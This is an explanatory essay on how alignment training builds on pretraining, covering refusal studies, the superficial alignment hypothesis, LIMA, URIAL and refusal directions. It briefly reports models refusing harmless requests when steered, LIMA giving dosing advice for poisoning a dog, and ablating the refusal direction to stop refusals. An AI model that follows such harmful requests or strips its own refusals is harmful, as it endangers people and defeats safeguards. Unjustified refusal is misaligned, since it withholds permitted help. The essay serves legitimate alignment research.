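# How alignment training depends on what a language model learned in pretraining

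## What do pretraining and alignment training each do, and what would count as reuse?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, academic papers and computer code. It can then write, translate and do arithmetic, but it has no consistent way of responding to requests, so developers train it further. Alignment training is the part of this later training that aims at good conduct. It includes safety fine-tuning, in which the model learns to decline harmful requests.

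Before alignment training, a model asked how to build a pipe bomb may simply write out the steps; afterwards, it replies that it can't help with that. Its pretraining text already contained many refusals, from shop assistants, lawyers and characters in novels, and plenty about bombs and why people should not build them. The change counts as reuse if alignment training only altered when or how strongly the model uses what it learned from that text. It counts as new construction if alignment training built machinery for recognising and declining such requests that pretraining had never supplied. If safe conduct rests on reuse, then what a model learned in pretraining limits what later training can achieve, and developers who care about conduct have a reason to look at the pretraining data too.

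### The stages of training

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During pretraining the right answer is whatever token does come next in the document, and the training procedure adjusts the model so as to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to each token xₜ that actually followed. Doing this well takes more than a feel for common phrases. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution. A model that predicts the solution accurately needs the method of long multiplication, just as a model that predicts a novel needs some account of what its characters believe and want.

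A base model is a language model that has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions as if continuing an exam paper. Developers can make it act roughly like an assistant without changing the model. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation.

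Many developers now add a midtraining stage, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of text. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes, but midtraining text usually mixes code, mathematics and written instructions with ordinary pretraining material.

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and it targets abilities such as coding as well as conduct. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example replies with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, but the loss usually counts only the tokens of the reply, not those of the user's request. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the difference log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)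 above its value in the model at the start of the stage. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a recipe for safety training across many languages, describes how developers teach refusal. After SFT, the model itself writes the candidate replies for DPO: three for each harmful prompt, two for each harmless one, and one further reply under a standing instruction that forces it to refuse. Nobody has to write the refusals because the model can already produce them on demand. This model had already been through instruction training and safety fine-tuning, so its ability to refuse is not evidence about base models. The recipe also adds short harmless requests that copy the sentence form of the harmful ones and, where it sounds natural,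 their sensitive wording. Without these, nearly every short request in the safety data would come with a refusal, and the model could learn to refuse requests because they are short rather than because they are harmful.

The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so we can compare the scale of the stages. The figures below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and describe the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without writing out its reasoning first.

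| Stage | Data | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens | no separate count |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | no separate count |
| Extension to long documents | 50 billion tokens | no separate count |
| SFT | 2,152,112 prompts | 110,295 prompts (5.1%) |
| DPO | 259,922 prompts | 26,671 prompts (10.3%) |
| RL | 171,950 prompts | no safety category |

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), on a sister model with almost the same instruction data, puts that SFT stage at 3.4 billion tokens, or about one for every 1,700 in pretraining. But the Instruct model started from a sibling that had already trained on some 45 billion tokens of worked reasoning, not from the base model. Even with those tokens included, SFT comes to less than one per cent of the pretraining total.

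On the Olmo team's safety tests, the Instruct model scored 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 at the end of training, so the later stages produced no overall gain on these tests. But when the team extended the RL stage of a larger Olmo model trained to reason at length, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the prompts for that stage had no safety category either. The gain may have come partly from chat prompts graded by another model, or from better reasoning about requests. Either way, data that developers don't label "safety" can also affect how safely a model behaves.

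Token counts also understate the compute RL uses, because the model must generate its replies before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that a model with N weights needs about 6N operations per token in pretraining or SFT, and 8N to 10N per generated token in RL. The stages also differ less in calendar time than the table suggests. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days of base training and 9 days of post-training, including trial runs at different settings.

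Post-training has grown since. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest had 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, about 1.9 trillion of midtraining and 330 billion of SFT, along with separate RL runs in five domains. Most of the post-training went into abilities such as search and tool use. The stages have also become less distinct. The K2 team added chat-format records of assistants at work during midtraining, and the Olmo team deliberately included instruction data in its midtraining mix. Such a "base model" has already been trained on a good deal of text in which an assistant does what a user asks.

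### Weights, activations, features and circuits

Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. One of the smaller *K2-Horizon* models has about nine billion weights. When a model processes a text, it uses its weights to compute activations, which are temporary numbers that depend on the text. The same *K2-Horizon* model does this in 36 successive steps, called layers, and each layer produces a list of 4,096 activations for each token.

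A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a concept, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is dangerous". Researchers often represent a feature as a direction, a vector v with as many entries as the activation list a. If v has length 1, the dot product a·v measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers can also change the activations while the model is running and see whether its replies change. They can add a multiple of v (steering) or subtract the part of a that lies along v (ablation). A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. For example, a refusal circuit might detect a dangerous request in the middle layers and raise the probability of "I can't" in the last ones.

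Concepts need not line up with single numbers in the list, so researchers need a tool for finding the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ,

where b is a constant, the d's are the dictionary's directions, and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any given token. The reconstruction is only approximate. And the dictionary depends on the model whose activations the SAE learned from: if the SAE has seen only a base model, it has no reason to contain an entry for a concept that first appears in alignment training.

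### Between reuse and new construction

An invented example shows how small a change can turn a model that complies into one that refuses. Given the request about the pipe bomb, a base model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.60 and "I can't" with probability 0.05. The odds of refusing rather than complying are therefore 1 to 12, and the natural log of those odds is about −2.48. If alignment training adds 4 to the log odds, which is the kind of change DPO makes directly, they become 1.52, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. Between these two openings, the probability of refusal rises from 8% to 82%.

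The model could already finish a sentence that began "I can't" before safety training, so the training has not given it a new ability to write refusals. It has made the model begin replies that way more often. The rest of a reply tends to follow from its opening, and Marks and colleagues similarly note that a reply that starts by complying usually continues to comply. Researchers call alignment shallow when safety training mainly changes these first few tokens.

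The same imaginary model also gets requests for bread recipes, where "Sure" has a probability of 0.90 and "I can't" 0.001. Adding 4 to the log odds of refusal here raises the probability of "I can't" to only about 6%, counting just those two replies. So a single constant shift separates bomb requests from bread requests, but only because the base model already gave them very different odds of refusal. If the odds had been the same, training would have had to make the size of the shift depend on the request's topic to separate them.

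That dependence could arise in more than one way. The base model might already have a feature for dangerous requests, formed from reading news and crime fiction, that had little influence on how replies begin. Training would then only have to connect it to the existing machinery for writing refusals. This is a mixed case, because the feature and the machinery are reused but the link between them is new. Alternatively, the base model might have separate features for weapons, poisons and fraud but no general one, and training would build a general feature for "requests to decline" from these. This is closer to new construction. The most extreme case would be a model that learns to answer dangerous requests with a number computed from their wording by a rule that no pretraining document followed, since neither the reply nor the procedure behind it would have been there to reuse.

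All training, including the constant shift in the example, changes weights, so changed weights don't show where a case falls on this range. The amount of data doesn't show this either, since a few thousand examples might be enough to build a small new circuit, and a few billion tokens might go into adjusting old ones. The superficial alignment hypothesis claims that knowledge and abilities come from pretraining and that later training mostly brings them out, which places most of alignment training near the reuse end. Testing it requires more specific evidence than weight changes or the amount of data.

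### Four tests

The most direct test of reuse is to check whether the behaviour, feature or circuit already exists in the base model, before alignment training. Marks and colleagues cite work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in which the assistant lies at one extreme and less assistant-like characters lie further away. The same axis was also found in the base versions of those models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. This finding shows that the axis existed before alignment training, but not that the aligned model relies on it. If midtraining included assistant conversations, the finding also does not show that ordinary web text was enough to produce the axis.

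In a causal test of whether the aligned model uses the mechanism, researchers steer with the feature or ablate it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues review, researchers took features that respond to sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in human writing and added them to a model's activations, and the assistant began to show those traits. This kind of result shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but researchers have to remove the feature to learn whether the behaviour depends on it. Adding a feature strongly enough may also produce a behaviour through a process that the model never uses on its own. A causal test on the aligned model alone also can't show when the mechanism arose.

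Researchers can also move a mechanism or a tool between the base model and the aligned one to see whether it still works. SAEs trained on base models typically do work on their post-trained versions, which suggests that the two share most of their concepts. But an SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still miss a few new features, and refusal might depend on exactly those. If a refusal direction from the aligned model makes the base model refuse, then the base model has the machinery that turns this signal into a refusal, but it may never produce the signal by itself. We would expect this if alignment training added a new trigger for machinery that already existed.

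The fourth test is to change the pretraining and see whether the aligned model differs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about one per cent of machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. All four then went through identical SFT and DPO, so any difference between the final models must come from the earlier data. Such data might shape what Tice and colleagues call the alignment prior, the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model produces when it plays a given character, such as an AI assistant.

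This is the only one of the four tests that manipulates pretraining itself. It takes roughly 20,000 hours of processor time per model, so researchers run it on fairly small models. It also provides little evidence about mechanism. If a difference survives alignment training, that training may have used features learned in pretraining, or it may just not have fully overcome a starting tendency. A null result could mean that alignment training creates what it needs, or that one per cent of the data was too little to matter.

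Reuse is easier to demonstrate than new construction. Researchers can support reuse by finding that a feature is present in the base model, that the aligned model's refusals depend on it, and that it works in both models. To demonstrate new construction, they have to show that something was absent from the base model, and a failed search may reflect only the limits of their tools. Marks and colleagues, who favour an account based largely on reuse, also note that their own evidence may be skewed, because features carried over from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than features that post-training builds from scratch. If so, reuse is more common among the mechanisms researchers have identified so far than in the models as a whole.

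## How much does alignment training add to what the model already has?

The superficial alignment hypothesis began as an explanation for how little training a chat assistant seemed to need. In early 2023, developers often fine-tuned models on tens of thousands or millions of examples, and some added reinforcement learning from human ratings. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained a competitive assistant on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. Their original hypothesis was that alignment teaches a model which of the many formats it has seen it should use with users. If so, a small set of well-chosen examples should be enough.

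### A thousand examples, then three

Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from web forums and how-to sites. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the replies all had the even, helpful tone of an assistant. The researchers trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on this set of about 750,000 tokens and called the result LIMA.

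Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's reply equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

Two smaller experiments support the hypothesis more specifically. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many forum answers did not improve the grades that ChatGPT gave its replies, but using more varied prompts and better answers did. LIMA's alignment training data had no conversations, and in live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 sample conversations, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty conversations are very few for learning how to follow a discussion, so the model had probably learned most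 of that in pretraining.

The evidence on safety was limited. Thirteen of the training prompts were harmful or malicious, each paired with a full or partial refusal. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when that intent was implicit. For example, when a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a sedating drug and gave dosing guidelines.

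Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, aligned base models without training them. They first measured what alignment training changes, token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat generate replies to 1,000 prompts, always using its most probable token. At each position, they gave its base model the same prompt and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style ("Thank", "However") or refusal ("sorry", "cannot"). The tokens that stated facts were mostly ones the base model ranked first.

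The URIAL method places a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens before each request to a base model. The prompt contains general instructions and three sample exchanges, in one of which the assistant declines to help torture a friend who stole money. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63, above the 4.44 of its official fine-tuned version, while Llama-2-7B scored slightly below its chat version (4.33 against 4.47). Safety scores changed most. On safety, Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with a bare question-and-answer template, 4.29 with the three examples and 4.97 with eight, against 5.00 for the chat version. No weights changed, so whatever the base model needed to refuse these requests was either already in its weights or in a prompt of about 2,000 tokens.

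The token count is weaker evidence than the prompt. The base model was continuing a reply that the chat model had begun, so its agreement doesn't show that it would have started the reply the same way. The 7.8% of tokens outside the base model's top three choices, about 16 in a reply of 200, are enough to determine whether the reply complies or refuses. Lin and colleagues themselves thought training might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

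### What further examples teach

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) replied to URIAL by testing base models with its prompt on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. The prompted models did fairly well on the first turn, but only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which Lin's team had already tested, matched their official fine-tuned versions. The prompted models did much worse on the second turn. This may be entirely because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation, so the result is better evidence about the prompt than about the base models.

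Tasks with right and wrong answers pose a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. The score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P = a·D^(1/b).

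For Llama-3-8B on grade-school word problems, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The fitted accuracy is therefore about 35% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, and each tenfold increase in data multiplies the accuracy by 1.35. The gain depends heavily on the task. For the same model in coding, b was 23.43, so ten times the data raises the score by only about a tenth.

LIMA's data experiment may have plateaued partly because of how its developers measured quality. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the LIMA team's grading instructions, preferred the first model's replies 84.4% of the time. A judge that rewards well-presented wrong answers can make a thousand examples look sufficient. Formatting errors had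 mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) extends this split to RL. In a one-billion-parameter model, a little supervised training on the form of a solution was enough to teach that form, and RL then improved the reasoning.

Raghavendra's team also found that fine-tuning can add facts, as one would expect of a method that uses the same next-token objective as pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each, one direct and one that took a further step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed singer. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy on the two-step questions from 12% to 37%. A copy that had first been trained on older multi-step questions went from 27% to 55%. The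 researchers conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge, but the two gains are nearly the same, at 25 and 28 points. The advantage of reasoning training is clearer when the event appears in the prompt, where the base model scored 34% and the copy 71%.

It is harder to say whether the extra examples built new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making behaviour a model can already produce more likely from widening the range of behaviour it can produce, and argues that both supervised training and RL can do either.

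For RL in mathematics, much of the recent evidence supports the first. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, repeated the token comparison on four pairs of models before and after RL. The RL model's top token differed from the base model's at only 1% to 4% of positions, and it was almost always among the base model's top five. When they generated text with the base model and substituted the RL model's token at just those positions, accuracy matched the RL model's exactly. That match is close to guaranteed, because substituting the RL model's token wherever the two differ reproduces the RL model's own text.

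Akgül and colleagues sampled several solutions per problem from the base model and kept only the problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. At the points where the model was most uncertain how to continue, they trained it to favour tokens from its correct solutions over those from its incorrect ones. With tens of problems and a few minutes of training, this method matched or beat full RL across three model families. All the solutions came from the base model, so the training improved the model's choice among solutions it could already write. The result does not cover problems that the base model never solves, and Akgül and colleagues cite other experiments in which RL produced real gains on problems at the edge of a model's competence.

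### How much fits in the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. In its final step, a language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers kept the rest of the base model unchanged, replaced W with W + ΔW, and trained ΔW to make the model's token probabilities match those of the aligned model as closely as possible. They define whatever ΔW can reproduce as superficial, because ΔW changes which token the model picks without changing how the model combines information from earlier in the text.

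The table shows the share of the aligned model's improvement that the corrected last layer did not reproduce, calculated from Chen and colleagues' scores.

| Test | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 47% | 38% | 75% | 62% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 6% | 33% | 26% | 26% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
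| Avoiding toxic text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One of their examples shows a mathematical error that correcting the last layer doesn't fix. When asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model added up the prices and ignored the quantities. With the corrected last layer, it set out the right steps but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The aligned model got the correct total, $694. The two totals differ by only one digit, so a count of changed tokens would barely reflect the error.

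The safety rows fit the reuse account well. Since the earlier layers are those of the base model, the information the new last layer uses to recognise a harmful request must already have been present in the base model's activations. However, all the requests in the refusal test were harmful, so a correction that made the model refuse nearly everything would also have scored perfectly. A related experiment makes this less likely. It used a chat model that complied with 96% of harmful requests after further training. When the researchers attached a version of the correction, compliance fell to 8%, and the model's score on a broad test of knowledge dropped by only one point.

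LIMA's data did much less for safety in the same tests. Training on it raised the rate of harmful replies from 66% to 84% in Llama-2 7B and lowered the rate only from 92% to 68% in Mistral. The thirteen refusals among its thousand examples seemed to work for a much larger model, but they are evidently not a dependable way to train a model for safety.

Oddly, this definition counts a change to the entire last layer as superficial, but would count a far smaller change to an earlier layer as deep. The last layer has one weight for every pairing of an activation with a token, which comes to more than 100 million in Llama-2 7B.

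### Measuring adaptation in bits

Training can improve a model's accuracy by adjusting very few parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through post-training, and trained only 13 added numbers, 26 bytes in all. Fixed matrices converted these numbers into changes across the model's layers. Training them with RL raised the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76% to 91%, while supervised training raised it to 83%. Under another test set-up in the same work, the model scored 88% before this training and 92% afterwards, so much of the 15-point gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

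Thirteen numbers, a thousand examples and a prompt of 1,011 tokens have no obvious common measure. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares them by turning each into a computer program and counting the program's bits.

In their framework a task T consists of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring answers. In grade-school mathematics the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

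C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

Without a language model, this program would have to contain everything needed to read a word problem and solve it, and would presumably be very long. Now suppose that the program can use a trained model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ) ≥ δ }.

The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

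I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ).

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that are complex on their own need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program. But any program that works sets an upper limit on C(T, δ | θ), so the researchers looked for short programs that did well. They had no comparable way to estimate C(T, δ), so they did not measure I.

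A prompt becomes a program that stores the prompt and places it before each question. An adapter (a small set of extra weights) becomes a program that stores those weights, typically at 16 bits each, and adds them to the model. Training data becomes a program that stores the examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers any questions.

The programs compress prompts and examples using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. This is the pretraining loss in different units, so examples take fewer bits the closer they are to what the model already expects. Standard software libraries and the work of finding the program don't count towards a program's length.

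Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this to SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, and to the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They used versions from the end of the first pretraining stage, before midtraining. On their own, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Much of that length is overhead, since a script that only runs the base model takes 2,952 bits.

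A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Instruction following, which here meant obeying checkable rules such as "use only lowercase", required larger programs. The models reached their best scores on it with programs of slightly over ten million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

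With a program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), the largest model solved 78.4% of the mathematics problems. The model's weights take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than 400,000 times as much as the program. This program scored only six points higher than the one that reached 72.2%, despite being about 275 times as long. Even the longest programs did not do much better.

The researchers use this pattern to answer the power-law objection. If the target score is part of the definition, scores that keep rising with more data don't contradict the hypothesis, because higher targets may need longer programs. This reply is fair, but it weakens the hypothesis. The 2023 version predicted that a small set of examples would be sufficient, whereas this one predicts only that a short program can achieve much of the performance, and it sets no threshold for "short" or "good". The researchers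 also reject Chen's definition, arguing that a model can already have knowledge that a last layer can't read. In their tests, retraining only that layer gave programs that were long and inaccurate.

### Reachable after pretraining, but not always cheaply

The strongest evidence that pretraining matters comes from a control with random weights. An untrained copy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored no higher than 1.1% in mathematics with any program, while the pretrained model reached 67.6% with its best program, so the programs evidently did not contain the ability.

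But the best scores sometimes needed long programs. The pretrained Olmo model needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best mathematics score, and SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion (6.2 gigabytes). That is roughly the size of all SmolLM3's weights, so a program that long could replace the model entirely instead of adapting it. After post-training, both models needed only about 10,000 bits, and longer programs made little difference. Vergara-Browne's team conclude that pretraining makes strong performance reachable and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

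The program for a post-trained model can be short because the weights now hold information that a longer program would otherwise have to supply, so a short program doesn't show that post-training adds little information. If the shortest program for the pretrained SmolLM3 really took 6.2 gigabytes, the later training must have put nearly that much relevant information into the weights.

However, the researchers' estimates are upper limits, and the true figure here is probably far lower. Their whole mathematics training set compresses to about 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes. A program that stored this data and repeated the training run that produced the replacement weights should get the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

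Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, which no program reached from the pretrained model. Some of that gain came from the post-training data, which for both models included training material for the mathematics and instruction-following tests. The comparison also appears to include midtraining, which for SmolLM3 used another 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 37.5 billion in post-training. So the stages after pretraining may add a lot to a model's abilities even if alignment training accounts for little of the gain.

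None of the three tasks measures safety. The closest evidence comes from the eight-example URIAL prompt and Chen's corrected last layer, which both suggest that a base model needs little extra information to refuse openly harmful requests. But a task's score in this framework is an average over typical inputs, and developers also care about rare, deliberately disguised requests. A short program could handle 95% of harmful requests, while handling the rest might require a much longer one. That would help explain why the Olmo team used over 100,000 safety prompts when LIMA had 13.

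Neither the length of a program nor the amount of training data shows whether fine-tuning reuses an existing feature or builds a new one. A program that stores a few dozen refusals and fine-tunes the model on them is equally short in both cases, because its length depends on the examples and not on the changes they cause. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the base model's activations.

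## Do models have the means to refuse before safety training?

Refusal is the best-studied test case for reuse. It is easy to count, since most refusals open with one of a few phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", and its internal representation is fairly simple. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) covers thirteen chat models, which have been through post-training, and reports that one direction in their activations largely controls whether they refuse. This refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. When the researchers added it to a chat model's activations, the model refused harmless requests too. In one case it declined to explain a machine learning algorithm because this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". Other interventions on the same direction can stop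 the model from refusing, so refusal depends on it.

To find out whether this direction is older than safety fine-tuning, researchers compare directions from the base and chat models by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. With 4,096 activations per token, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero, so a cosine of 0.15 is low but still not what we'd expect from chance.

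### Base models that refuse

The same 2024 work on refusal directions assumed that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Later that year, researchers tested this on the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They formatted 100 harmful requests as user messages to an assistant and had each model write the assistant's reply. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model raised the base models' refusals above 88%, but also made them refuse harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, the base model's own refusals depended on the same direction as the chat model's, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly strengthened a mechanism that already worked.

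LLaMA 1 was different. Its base version refused about half of the requests, but its replies were short and blunt, and often gave not understanding or not knowing how as the reason. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Vicuna's refusals depended on the direction found in Vicuna, but not on the one found in the base model. The base model's refusals did not seem to depend on any single direction.

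The most obvious explanation is the date of the training data. LLaMA 1's developers collected its web pages before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the data could not have included ChatGPT's refusals. It could have included many forum replies from people who said they were sorry but couldn't help. A model that learned to refuse from such replies would plausibly treat refusal as a form of not knowing the answer, and fine-tuning would then have to teach it to object to requests. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, which sometimes only repeated the request. Its pretraining differed from that of the newer models in other ways too, and we can't tell from a single older model which of these differences mattered.

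The dates also raise an objection to the results for Qwen and Gemma. If a "base" model's pretraining data contains thousands of chatbot refusals, its own refusals may come from an earlier chatbot's alignment training. The developers of Qwen2, the version after the one tested, reported that they put instruction data into pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. Gemma 2's developers filtered their pretraining data to reduce unsafe content, which could also make refusals more likely by removing documents in which someone answers a dangerous question. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, also found some refusals in pretrained Qwen models and suspect that these models had already been partially aligned.

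The objection seriously weakens Qwen and Gemma as evidence that ordinary web text teaches a model to refuse the way a chatbot does, but it does not explain why older models refuse at all. Pythia 12B, which was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant layout. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. Pretraining on older text therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn that an assistant may decline, and how often it declines depends heavily on the character the prompt describes.

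Researchers still disagree on whether base models refuse. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal as absent in base models, while *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a refusal rate of 21% in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. Du's team used a user-and-assistant layout. Galichin's team gave the base model only the request and a line break, as did the work that first described the refusal direction. A base model may well continue such a prompt with another request, which is neither compliance nor refusal. The scoring also adds some noise, because a search for phrases like "I can't" can count confused replies as refusals.

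### Facts, truth and refusal

Du and colleagues compared refusal with other things that post-training might change. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a version after SFT, and the Instruct version, which has been through all of post-training. They repeated parts of the work on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models.

They first looked for where the models hold factual knowledge. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked it to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then ran the model on the same statement again, but replaced its activations at one layer and one token with those it had produced for the true statement "The city of Paris is in France". If the answer moved towards "TRUE", the activations at that layer and token carried information about the fact. They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the model's knowledge affects its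 answer.

Across seven sets of statements, the maps of the base and post-trained Llama models correlated at about 0.98 or more. This was also true of facts taken from the fine-tuning data. The Mistral maps matched nearly as well, except on one set of statements that the SFT version judged so badly that its map meant little. The researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them, so the correlations mainly show that the strongest locations stayed the same. In all the models, these locations were the subject of the statement, the object and the last token.

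Du's team also moved activations between models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but transfers in the other direction often failed. Post-training evidently kept the old representations of facts usable and added some that the base model could not use.

The direction for truthfulness changed even less. The researchers calculated it in the same way as for refusal, by subtracting a model's average activations on false statements from those on true ones, and the base, SFT and Instruct models had very similar directions. A classifier built from the base model's direction could separate true statements from false ones using the Instruct model's activations. Its accuracy was always within four percentage points of the accuracy of a classifier built from the Instruct model's own direction. Adding the base model's direction also changed the Instruct model's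 answers about as effectively as adding its own.

The team also identified ten neurons in each base model that adjust how confident its predictions are. At least eight of them were also among the ten identified in the model's post-trained version, so these neurons can't explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from base models.

Refusal was the exception, because the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and Instruct models. The table shows how often each post-trained model refused harmless requests after the researchers added a refusal direction to its activations.

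| Post-trained model | Nothing added | Its own direction added | Base model's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude from this that a refusal direction works when moved from the post-trained model to the base model, but not the other way round. The first claim rests on the 2024 experiments with Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA 1, because Du and colleagues' refusal tests only moved directions from the base model to the post-trained model.

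Refusal therefore shows the opposite pattern to factual knowledge, which transferred easily from base models to chat models but with difficulty in the other direction. The base models responded to the chat models' refusal signal, but the Llama Instruct and Gemma chat models hardly responded to the signal from their base models, which suggests that something else triggers their refusals. This fits the mixed case, in which the parts of refusal come from pretraining but the trigger is learned later.

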